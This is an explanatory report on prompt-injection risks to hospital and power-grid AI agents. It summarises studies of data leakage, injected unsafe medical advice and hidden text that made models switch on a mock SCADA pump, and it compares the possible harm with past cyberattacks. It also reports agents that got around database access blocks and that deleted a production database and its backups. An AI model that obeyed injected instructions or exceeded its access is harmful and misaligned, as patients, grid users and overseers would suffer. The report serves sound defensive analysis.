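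Most of the six models leaked data in about 20% of attempts on the original 16 tasks, and the worst, Llama 4, did so in 40%. The researchers then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They worked best when the user's request resembled the theft. An agent already looking up account information was more likely to leak it than one making a payment.

The models treated some data as more sensitive than other data. Every model except Llama 4 refused all injected requests for a password alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93% of injected requests for details such as a balance and an address, but no password. Several models that refused to reveal a password still sent the other details requested in the same sentence.

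This last finding is a bad sign for hospitals. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the caution about passwords. A diagnosis or a list of medicines may not prompt the same caution, because hospital staff ask for this information all day and routinely include it in letters to other doctors. The high success rate on look-up tasks is also worrying, since looking up information is much of what a hospital agent does.

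The percentages apply only partly to hospitals. All six models are now old, and the newest ones resist injections far better in other tests. The bank's agent could email anyone, which made it easy to send data out, and the test assumed an attacker who knew more about the system than most outsiders would. Knowing the names of both the user and the model raised the success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%.

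An attack on a hospital agent could also expose more people, because the agent might be able to open thousands of charts, whereas the invented agent leaked details of only the customer it was serving. An experiment that better resembled a hospital would give the agent a realistic set of patients and measure how many records each successful attack exposed.

### When an injection changes medical advice

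An attacker may want to change what a patient or doctor is told rather than steal anything. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, using simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They wrote 12 scenarios, on problems such as headache, high blood pressure and nausea in pregnancy. In each, the attacker tried to promote a product, from red ginseng to thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects.

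The study included 216 conversations, 108 with an attack and 108 controls without one. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment before it reached the model. Some instructions used the patient's details to make the product sound suitable. Others supplied invented research or guidelines, mainly to support the most dangerous recommendations.

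The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with four of the 108 controls. When the patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, the model's advice was still unsafe in 75 of the attacked conversations.

The models tested, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and cheap. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In October 2025 Lee and colleagues therefore tried a refined attack on three of that year's leading models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all six.

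Five conversations are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, at the 95% confidence level. The result still shows that the leading models of 2025 could make a catastrophic recommendation, and none of them made one in the control conversations.

The attacker in this study also had an unusually strong position. In the follow-up, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it was sent, so the model received the attacker's instructions as part of the patient's message. Training a model to distrust letters and web pages would do little to prevent this. An attacker who controls the browser might also be able to change the answer on the patient's screen without fooling the model. The study is therefore better evidence about how models treat false medical claims than about the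 danger of a hostile referral letter.

### Obeying an injection and causing serious harm

An attack on a medical model might make it cite a weak source, or it might make it tell somebody having a heart attack to stay at home. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates such outcomes by grading each answer's potential for harm from 0 to 4. It has 9,697 items, most of them harmless or borderline questions included for comparison. An attack counts as successful if the answer scores at least 2 (moderate harm), and as a serious clinical harm if it scores at least 3.

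The benchmark places attacks either in the user's question or in a document that the model has retrieved, such as a false update to a treatment guideline. These are the results for six of the 13 models, without added defences:

| Model | Attack in the question: succeeded | Attack in the question: serious harm | Attack in a document: succeeded | Attack in a document: serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
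| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Attacks hidden in documents succeeded 59.4% of the time against both Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but they led to serious harm in only 1.6% of cases for the Qwen model and 37.5% for the Llama model. A hospital that compared the two by attack success rate alone would miss this difference. The last three models in the table had extra training on medical material, which gave them no obvious protection.

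The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model graded the answers, and about 27% of its verdicts were unusable. Lee, Jang and Choi counted those cases as unsafe, which they describe as the cautious choice for a safety test, so some of the rates are probably too high. But this can't explain the low figure for Qwen-2.5-32B, because unusable verdicts would have raised it. Two doctors who graded 300 answers agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was serious, but that doesn't show that the AI grader was equally reliable.

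The models are also old, and anyone can download them. The test began after the malicious document had reached the model, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a false guideline into the hospital's library and then get the software to select it. The benchmark's rates therefore apply only to attacks that have completed both steps.

### How a false entry misleads later readers

A false entry in a patient's chart can mislead staff long after the agent writes it. Suppose the referral letter makes the agent add a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have. Months later, the patient arrives with a serious infection, and the prescribing software warns against penicillin. The doctor chooses another antibiotic, which may work less well or have worse side effects. If the agent had deleted a real allergy instead, the doctor would see no warning.

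The entry also looks more trustworthy than the letter did. A doctor can question an odd claim in a stranger's letter, but once the agent has copied it into the allergy list, it looks like any other fact in the hospital's record unless the software shows where it came from. A forged letter could fool a clerk too, but an agent with broad write access could repeat the mistake in many charts before anyone noticed.

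An omission may be even harder to catch. An instruction hidden in an X-ray report could make an agent leave a small shadow on the lung out of its summary, so that nobody books the follow-up scan. A clinician checking the summary would see nothing wrong and would have to read the original report to find the omission.

Other AI systems then read the chart. Art can prepare a doctor for an appointment by picking out topics from the record, and a false entry could easily be among them. Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York found that language models repeated or elaborated on false medical details in up to 83% of simulated cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A prompt warning the models about possible errors reduced the rate, but not to zero.

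A larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested something closer to an altered chart. The researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation, including real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Models were far more likely to accept a false claim if it was written with a doctor's authority, as Science-Based Medicine reported. Most chart entries are written that way, including those that an agent drafts in a doctor's name.

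The error can also spread beyond the hospital. Epic's systems took part in the exchange of 9 billion patient records in 2025, many with hospitals and clinics that use other software. If another hospital copies the false allergy into its own records, a doctor comparing the two records would find that they agree, although both entries came from the same letter. If the first hospital later corrects its record, the correction may never reach the copy.

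Hospitals normally file referral letters in the patient's record, so the white line may remain there after the first agent has ignored it. Any agent that later opens the letter will read the instruction. That agent might run on a weaker model or have wider permissions than the first one, and its designers may have assumed that text from the hospital's own records was safe.

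## How could one prompt change the settings of a power grid?

A malicious prompt could change a grid setting in two ways. An agent with permission to write to the control system could send the command itself, or an agent that only gives advice could lead an engineer to enter a false value. The language-model tools that grid operators have described so far mostly answer questions, summarise and help with planning. The agents that can open lines or adjust generators are research prototypes that run on simulated grids. The evidence for a direct attack therefore comes from mock-ups and computer models, and none of the tests described below used a live grid.

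### From the office network to the equipment

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The Purdue model is a common way to describe how OT connects to office computers. Its levels run from the equipment at the bottom to the business network at the top. The table below follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The grid examples are not from that document.

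| Level | Contents | Grid example | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Business networks | Email, contractors' work orders | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of OT data |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
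| 1 | Local controllers | Controller in a substation | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, circuit breakers | Supplying data to train models |

Readings travel up the levels and commands travel down. To open a breaker, SCADA sends a message from level 2 to a controller at level 1, which operates the breaker's mechanism at level 0. A contractor's work order arrives at level 4, on the office network. Firewalls between the office and control networks should prevent an outsider from using that access to send commands to SCADA.

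An agent that can read work orders and write to SCADA gives attackers a way around that barrier. The attacker's text enters at level 4 with the work order. The agent then sends the command through a connection the company set up for it, so a firewall would not normally block it.

Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, according to CISA, and may work on data exported from the OT network. The AI at levels 0 to 3 is mainly predictive models. A model that takes in only measurements can't follow an instruction hidden in a work order, although false measurements can still make its output wrong. This division may not last, since CISA reports that suppliers are building AI directly into control equipment and expects devices whose AI helps engineer and modify the controls.

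If data only flows out of the OT network, a misled language model has no direct route back to the equipment, but people may still act on what it writes. In the hypothetical work-order case, the agent prepares the settings for a voltage regulator. If an engineer then copies the attacker's voltage into SCADA, it moves from level 4 to level 2 despite the one-way data flow.

### Which grid agents can issue commands?

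*GAIA* (2024) describes one of four research systems that come up often in discussions of grid agents. The system is a language model with extra training for power dispatch, the job of deciding how much each generator should produce. It did better than the general-purpose model LLaMA2 on several measures in a benchmark called ElecBench. Its developers present it mainly as a way to help power dispatchers make decisions.

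GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lets engineers study a grid by typing questions. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) call it an early prototype in *GridMind*. A user might ask it to raise the demand at one point in the network, or to find the line whose loss would do the most damage. The language model passes the calculation to conventional software and explains the result. GridMind can change the network it studies, but that network is a standard test case inside a simulator.

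Grid-Agent (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) goes further because it is designed to fix problems such as overloaded lines. It has tools to open and close lines, place and run batteries, and cut customers' demand. One agent writes a plan and a second carries it out on an isolated copy of the network. A third then recalculates the power flows and reverses the changes if they haven't worked or have caused new problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as exploratory and not ready for use.

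The fourth, PowerAgent, is an open-source project that connects language models to the software engineers use for grid studies. Its founders presented it to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, in December 2025. *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) described agents as co-pilots that use trusted programs such as PSS/E under human guidance. PSS/E simulates a transmission grid, so an agent that opens a line in it opens that line only in the simulation.

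*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a proposal for checking agents' commands, classes all four systems as "action-executing". The GridMind and Grid-Agent papers report actions only on simulated networks, so the label does not show that either system has controlled a real grid. The concern is still real, because Grid-Agent already writes its plans as structured tool calls, and a developer with access to a control system could connect similar calls to SCADA instead of a simulator.

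Grid operators have been more cautious with the tools they use themselves. CAISO, which runs most of California's high-voltage grid, is testing a language model that helps staff coordinate requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. The software company OATI built the tool, called Genie. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI consulted more than 200 CAISO staff and trained Genie's models on past outages and operating procedures. Neither source says that Genie operates equipment.

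A maintenance tool that sends no commands could still affect the grid through the outage schedule. In a hypothetical case, two companies ask to take neighbouring lines out of service on the same day, and text hidden in one request makes the tool leave the conflict out of its summary. Staff might then approve both outages and weaken the grid. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* warns more generally that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage.

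Other tools help operators interpret what is happening. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, offers aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and picks out the critical ones. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services on AI to help operators decide things such as where to shut off power during a wildfire. They plan to test it in the laboratory's operations centre and aim to support human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

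Utilities, the companies that deliver electricity to customers, use AI mainly to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Such a utility would struggle to trace a bad recommendation back to a planted sentence.

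Some AI may already have a more direct role. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault normally means operating switches. But RAND is writing about AI in general, and CISA's account suggests that systems this close to the equipment are usually predictive models. Language-model agents may follow. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced funding for the "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", an EPRI project for local distribution grids.

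### What an agent might be allowed to change

A future grid agent might have commands similar to those of the prototypes. GridDebugAgent, which appears in the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), can adjust generators, reduce customers' demand, switch lines and control voltage in a simulated network.

Generator output has to match demand from moment to moment. A command to lower a generator's output reduces the steam, gas or water that drives it. If nothing makes up the difference, generators across the grid slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Too much output raises the frequency. Moving production from one power station to another can overload a line even if total output stays the same, because the power takes a different route to customers.

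Load shedding means deliberately cutting power to some customers. Operators use it as a last resort when supply falls short or a line is about to overload. It is also the most direct way for a malicious command to cause a blackout, because no other failure is needed.

Line switching opens or closes the breakers at the ends of a line. When a line opens, its power shifts almost instantly to any remaining paths, which may not have the capacity to carry it. Closing a line can be worse, because it could electrocute a repair crew working on it.

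A voltage setpoint is the voltage that a regulator, transformer or generator is set to maintain. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses the normal American limits of 95% to 105% of the nominal voltage, or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Voltage above this range can damage appliances and grid equipment, while low voltage can make motors draw more current and overheat. One setpoint may affect every customer on a feeder, the local line from a substation to homes and businesses.

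Export limits apply to distributed energy resources (DERs), which are small generators and batteries connected to the local grid, such as rooftop solar panels. The power they send into a feeder raises the voltage nearby. Operators may therefore cap DER exports on a sunny day when demand is low, and a command that lifts the cap at the wrong time can push the voltage above its limit. On Xia's simulated feeder, the substation keeps the voltage at 102% of nominal, so the solar panels can raise it by only three percentage points before it reaches the limit.

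Relay settings differ from the rest because changing them may have no immediate effect. A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. Its settings determine how large the current must be, and how long it must last, before the relay acts. If they are too sensitive, the relay may disconnect a healthy line that is carrying a heavy load, and if they are not sensitive enough, it may let a short circuit continue until the equipment is destroyed. The commands listed for Grid-Agent, GridDebugAgent and TwinGridShield don't include changing relay settings, so an agent of this kind would need another tool to do it.

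### Hidden text that switched on a simulated pump

In July 2025, the security blogger veganmosfet showed in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* how an office document could lead to an industrial command. The blogger installed a free connector that lets an AI assistant read and write values in WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software. The connector used the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Epic also plans to support. The connector was real, but the control system behind it was a simple mock-up.

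The user asked the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4, to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The PDF appeared to be an employee's request for a salary review, but it also contained an instruction to switch on a pump. The instruction was in small white text on a white background, and it was encoded in a form that a person couldn't easily read. Claude wrote a normal summary of the salary request and also called the tool that turned on the pump.

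The demonstration involved no real plant, and the damage to several machines described in the post is fictional. The demonstration also depended on the user having clicked "always accept" for this type of request after tiring of the confirmation prompts. Otherwise, the assistant would have asked for confirmation before switching on the pump.

This attack is simpler than stealing patient records. As veganmosfet points out, it needed only hostile text and an agent able to act, because the command itself caused the harm. Filters that stop confidential data from leaving an organisation would not have prevented the attack.

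A follow-up in November, veganmosfet's *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, tried the same idea on six models, ranging from Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5. This time the blogger built both the agent and the mock SCADA system, and hid the instruction in transparent text on a web page. All six models followed the instruction and switched on the pump.

The same planted text worked on all four open models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text, and GPT-5 took the most effort. Two written warnings failed to stop the attacks. The system prompt told the agent to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the pump tool's description cautioned that it controlled real industrial equipment.

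The experiment shows that the attack was possible on each model, but not how often it would work, because the blogger could revise the text until it succeeded and reported no success rates. The agent also had no permission prompts, which made it an easier target than the assistant in July, and the models are now old. Still, one person with free software built the whole route from a web page to a pump command, so a company could create the same weakness by accident when it connects an assistant to its control system.

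### False information without a false command

Attackers may also try to mislead the people or agents who decide what to do. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024), an early study of this, used language models to sort 423 messages from public news sources by whether they described an incident at a renewable energy facility, such as a turbine blade falling off. Li and colleagues then added a sentence to every message telling the model to answer yes, to answer no, or to reverse its answer. They later updated the study with newer models, including Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.

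GPT-4 classified 93.8% of the original messages correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.9% when the added text demanded a yes, 52.2% when it demanded a no, and 43.4% when it asked for the reverse. When the text demanded a no, all five models missed every real incident, about 200 in total, so a utility that relied on such a system would have received no warning of them. The remaining accuracy came from messages for which "no" was the right answer.

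Li and colleagues also tested a control-centre assistant that held detailed records but was supposed to give only summaries. In 100 tests per model, all five models refused a plain request for the full data but released it every time when the request was worded more cleverly. The records were public statistics on electricity meters, used in place of confidential information. Neither experiment involved grid commands, and most of the models are now several generations old.

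Xia ran a more realistic test in November 2026 with current models. The agent had to decide whether to let groups of solar plants export more power on a simulated feeder. An attacker had falsified the data from the solar plants, so the grid appeared to have more spare capacity than it did. Such data is a plausible target, since in 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major solar suppliers. The agent could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker couldn't alter.

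The three Claude models usually checked the meters without being told to. Across 174 trials with unsafe requests and false solar data, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. Xia then added a note in which the company managing the solar plants said verification was not required. With the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Claude Opus 5.5 approved none.

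These numbers are too small to rank the models, and a model that fails about 10% of the time could still have no failures in 29 attempts. The note was also fixed in advance, but it is a useful example because it didn't ask for any particular command. Like the contractor's false assurance that the control room had approved a new voltage, it gave the agent a reason to skip a check.

The likely damage was modest. Xia designed the unsafe requests to raise the feeder's highest voltage to between 105.05% and 106.5% of nominal. On a 120-volt supply, the top of that range is about 128 volts, and the limit is 126. An overvoltage of this size could strain equipment or make some solar plants disconnect, but it would be unlikely to black out a region.

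### A valid command that overloads a line

Rafy describes a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command would pass any format check, because the line exists and opening it is a normal operation, but it could still be dangerous.

Suppose a grid has three buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle, and each line can safely carry 110 megawatts (MW). A power station at bus 1 sends 150 MW to customers at bus 3. The power can go straight from bus 1 to bus 3, or take the longer path through bus 2.

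It uses both paths at once, and the split depends on their reactance, which is a line's opposition to alternating current. In the standard simplified calculation, known as DC power flow,

flow = d ÷ x

where d is the difference between the voltage angles at the two ends of a path (how far one end's alternating voltage runs ahead of the other's) and x is the path's reactance. Both paths start at bus 1 and end at bus 3, so d is the same for both. The longer path has two lines and therefore twice the reactance, which means that it carries half as much power. The direct line takes 100 MW and the longer path takes 50 MW. Every line is within its rating.

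Now the agent opens the direct line. The customers at bus 3 still want 150 MW, and all of it has to go through bus 2. Both of the remaining lines carry 150 MW, which is 36% more than their rating:

150 ÷ 110 ≈ 1.36

The same command would have been safe if customers had needed only 100 MW, because the longer path could have carried all of it with 10 MW to spare. The command's wording is the same in both cases. Software could tell them apart by simulating the result before sending the command, if its model of the grid was correct.

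A language model may not notice by itself that a change to the grid's settings is harmful, even when nobody is attacking the model. The tutorial on smart-grid agents tested a model that had to propose a repair for a faulty network in one step, without simulating the result, checking it and trying again. The model cleared every violation in 0%, 23.1% and 0% of cases across three test sets. An agent that struggles to predict what its own repairs will do could easily accept a harmful instruction that comes with a plausible engineering reason.

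### What still stands between the command and a blackout

An overloaded line does not necessarily cause a blackout. Power companies designed their grids to cope with equipment failures and human mistakes long before anyone connected a language model to them. Those protections also apply to an agent's commands, but some don't help in this case.

Interlocks block operations that are always dangerous in a given situation, such as connecting a live line to earth or opening a switch that can't safely interrupt a current. Controllers may also reject a setpoint outside a fixed range. Neither safeguard would stop the command in the example, because circuit breakers are designed to interrupt current and operators routinely open healthy lines. An attacker changing a voltage could also choose a harmful value within the permitted range.

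Spare capacity offers more protection. Operators of large grids normally plan for the sudden loss of any single line or generator, a rule known as N-1. Running the triangle at 150 MW breaks this rule, because losing any one line would overload the remaining path. A careful operator would limit the flow to 110 MW, with about 73 MW on the direct line and 37 MW on the longer path. The agent could then open the direct line without overloading anything.

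GridMind's contingency tool looks for places where a grid lacks this margin. In one example from Jin and colleagues, removing one line from a standard 118-bus test network pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one bus to 92.8% of nominal. An attacker would prefer to target a line like that, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the grid or an agent that will do the search.

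The margin covers one loss at a time. If the line between buses 1 and 2 is already out for maintenance, the direct line is the only connection left, and opening it cuts off bus 3. An agent with permission to switch many lines could also open several in a row, and N-1 planning protects much less against that than against a single bad command.

Protective relays limit damage to the grid, but some customers may still lose power. If the overload in the triangle lasts too long, a relay may disconnect one of the two remaining lines before it overheats. This saves the line, but the customers at bus 3 lose all 150 MW. On a larger grid, the power from the disconnected line would move to other lines and might overload them. Other relays automatically cut off blocks of customers if the frequency falls too far, to keep the rest of the grid running.

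The operators in the control room may be able to prevent this. A moderately overloaded line usually takes some minutes to heat up, which gives them time to close the direct line again or reduce demand at bus 3 by 40 MW. But they first have to notice the alarm and understand its cause. Rafy lists the notes attached to alarms as one place where an attacker could plant text. If the operators rely on an AI summary of those alarms, a second hidden instruction could make the AI leave out the overload.

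## How much harm could follow, and could it be undone?

A search on 6 December 2026 found no hospital breach or power outage that anyone had publicly traced to a prompt injection. The search could have missed cases, and victims don't always publish the cause of an incident. Estimates of the possible harm therefore have to rely on similar events, mainly conventional cyberattacks, equipment failures and accidents with AI agents. These show how much damage follows when a hospital or grid loses its data or controls, but not how likely a prompt injection is to cause that loss.

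### Harm from AI agents so far

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 public reports about AI agents and other autonomous systems, collected up to 5 September 2026. Of these, 184 involved actual harm. Demonstrations and flaws that researchers reported to the supplier, including EchoLeak, account for 285 records, and only five of those involved actual harm. Another 92 records describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those involved actual harm. The registry contains only what people chose to disclose, so these numbers can't show how often agents fail.

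Hospitals have already leaked patient data through AI, but by simpler means than malicious prompts. An employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to an unapproved public AI tool, possibly exposing the details of more than 3,100 people, according to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* (2026). Loma Linda University Health in California had a similar accident in May during a research study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data exposure*.

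AI agents have also broken into systems without a malicious prompt. In June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got around blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics database, read non-public files and wrote new ones. *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (Whiteman, Gold and Saltman) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In September, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covered a case in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and used it to reach personal data. That agent was the intruder, whereas a prompt injection would turn an organisation's own agent against it.

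The lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety, because many hospital agents are new and a successful attack could go unnoticed. Epic found that some configurations of MyChart, its patient portal, could let someone view records without the audit trail recording it, according to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Hospitals also may not know about every agent they have. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) identifies unauthorised agents as a growing problem. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers found 32% more malicious injection attempts on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, though none was particularly sophisticated.

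### What cyberattacks have done to hospitals

The largest health data breach on record began in February 2024 at Change Healthcare, an American company that passes bills and insurance approvals between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Criminals used a stolen password to log in through a remote-access page that didn't require a second form of identification. They copied data, then locked the company's systems with ransomware, software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. UnitedHealth, which owns the company, eventually estimated that the breach affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. It estimated its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion in 2024.

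Change Healthcare did not treat patients, but 74% of the nearly 1,000 hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment.

Four months later, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The two hospital trusts hit hardest postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Staff couldn't match patients' blood types as quickly as usual, so they used more O-type blood, which is safe for most people, and the health service had to appeal for donors. Synnovis estimated its costs at £32.7 million. The criminals also published stolen patient data.

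One patient died unexpectedly during the Synnovis disruption. King's College Hospital said in 2025 that its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Such links are hard to establish in individual cases. When a woman died in 2020 after ransomware forced a Düsseldorf hospital to turn her ambulance away, German prosecutors concluded that they couldn't blame the attack for her death.

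Better evidence comes from comparing many hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay linked a list of ransomware attacks to billing records from Medicare, the American insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. The total would be higher if it included younger patients, or people who died because an ambulance took them further away.

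These deaths followed system outages, which are not the most likely result of a prompt injection. An agent that can read charts and send messages can leak patient data without disrupting care, though the patients may suffer fraud, blackmail or embarrassment. A misled agent could disable a system only if it had permission to delete data or change how the system runs.

The harm from altered records falls somewhere between that of leaks and that of shutdowns. A false allergy or a missing scan result affects only the patients whose charts the agent changed, but it could kill one of them, and staff would have no warning that the record was wrong. During a ransomware attack, staff at least know that they have lost their information and can switch to paper. None of the large hospital attacks described here shows how much harm quietly altered charts cause, so this is the least certain part of any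 estimate.

### What attacks and failures have done to grids

The first documented attack on operational technology (OT) to cause a large blackout hit Ukraine in December 2015, according to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026). The table compares it with four later events. The Iberian blackout was far larger than any of them, but it was not caused by an attack.

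| Event | Who lost power | For how long | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Intruders opened breakers through the operators' own control software |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's demand at that hour | About an hour | Malware sent switching commands at a transmission substation |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Not published | Not published | Intruders used a substation's control software to open breakers, during missile strikes |
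| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly 60 million people | Up to about 16 hours | Rising voltage made power stations disconnect one after another |
| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | No outage | Intruders disabled controllers and communications at about 30 wind and solar farms |

The 2015 attack most closely resembles what could happen with a misled agent, because it started with malicious email attachments in the office network and ended with valid commands from legitimate control software. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the intruders targeted the substations that lower the voltage for delivery to consumers. But they had spent months inside the networks of three companies, and they did more than open the breakers. They also erased computers, flooded a call centre with calls and damaged the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so engineers had to drive there and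 close the breakers by hand. A single injected command could open breakers in the same way, but it could not carry out the sabotage that slowed the repair.

In Poland, the intruders reached many more sites, but nobody lost power. They damaged controllers and cut communications with the grid operator, but the wind and solar farms kept generating. They also attacked a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but the heat stayed on. In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers took a small British power plant offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on the country's supply (Help Net Security, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). A grid with enough reserve can lose a plant like that without its customers noticing.

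Bad weather regularly does more damage than any of the cyberattacks in the table. Winter Storm Blair cut power to more than 300,000 American customers in January 2025, according to POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026).

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after the voltage in Spain's transmission grid, already unsteady, began to climb. Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some that disconnected had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. Without them the voltage rose further, and more stations disconnected. The lines were also carrying less power, which raised the voltage again. The blackout reached the whole peninsula about half a minute after the first large disconnection.

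Wrong commands could in principle start the same chain of events, for example by raising voltages or disabling voltage control at many power stations at once. One wrong setpoint on a local feeder would be far too small to start it, and so would the slight overvoltages in Xia's simulated attack. The Iberian grid collapsed because many large plants reacted to the same problem within seconds.

### What decides how far the damage spreads

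The same malicious sentence could expose one chart or a million. Most of the difference comes from how much the agent can reach, how fast it works and how long it takes someone to stop it. If an agent opens r charts a minute for t minutes at each of k hospitals, the number exposed is at most

r × t × k

In an example with invented figures, an agent that opens 30 charts a minute could read 43,200 in a day. If 50 hospitals used the same product and the same malicious letter worked at all of them, the agents could read 2.16 million charts in a day. An agent that can open only the chart of the patient named in the letter would expose one chart at each hospital, however fast it worked.

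Speed matters most when an action is hard to reverse. In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misunderstood a routine task and deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A person watching the agent would have had almost no chance to intervene. This was an accident, but a malicious instruction could have used the same permissions.

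Slow discovery can do just as much harm. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian database in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. The message went to a public mailbox, so the responsible minister didn't hear about it for another five days. An agent altering hospital charts for that long could affect thousands of appointments.

A weakness in one shared supplier can cause incidents at many organisations. The attack on Change Healthcare had a national effect because so many hospitals and pharmacies relied on the company. Indiana's state cybersecurity council expects criminals to keep targeting EHR vendors, transcription services and cloud platforms, and clinics to suffer through no fault of their own (IECC, 2026). AI agents often run on shared platforms too. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that the security company Capsule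 Security found attackers could use public web forms to extract confidential data from agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. Both suppliers issued patches, but until then any organisation with a similar set-up could have had the same problem.

On the grid, a shared supplier can give an attacker access to many solar installations at once. A solar inverter converts the panels' output into the alternating current the grid uses, and many inverters take instructions from the manufacturer's cloud platform. The 46 flaws that Forescout disclosed in 2025 could have let an attacker take over whole fleets of inverters, as Xia notes. The attacker wouldn't have needed to break into each home or solar farm, because the platform was already connected to all of them.

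The size of the fleet matters a great deal. All 26 solar installations on Xia's feeder have a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. The large grid that covers most of continental Europe keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW. An attacker would have to switch off about 369 feeders like Xia's to use it all:

3,000 ÷ 8.13 ≈ 369

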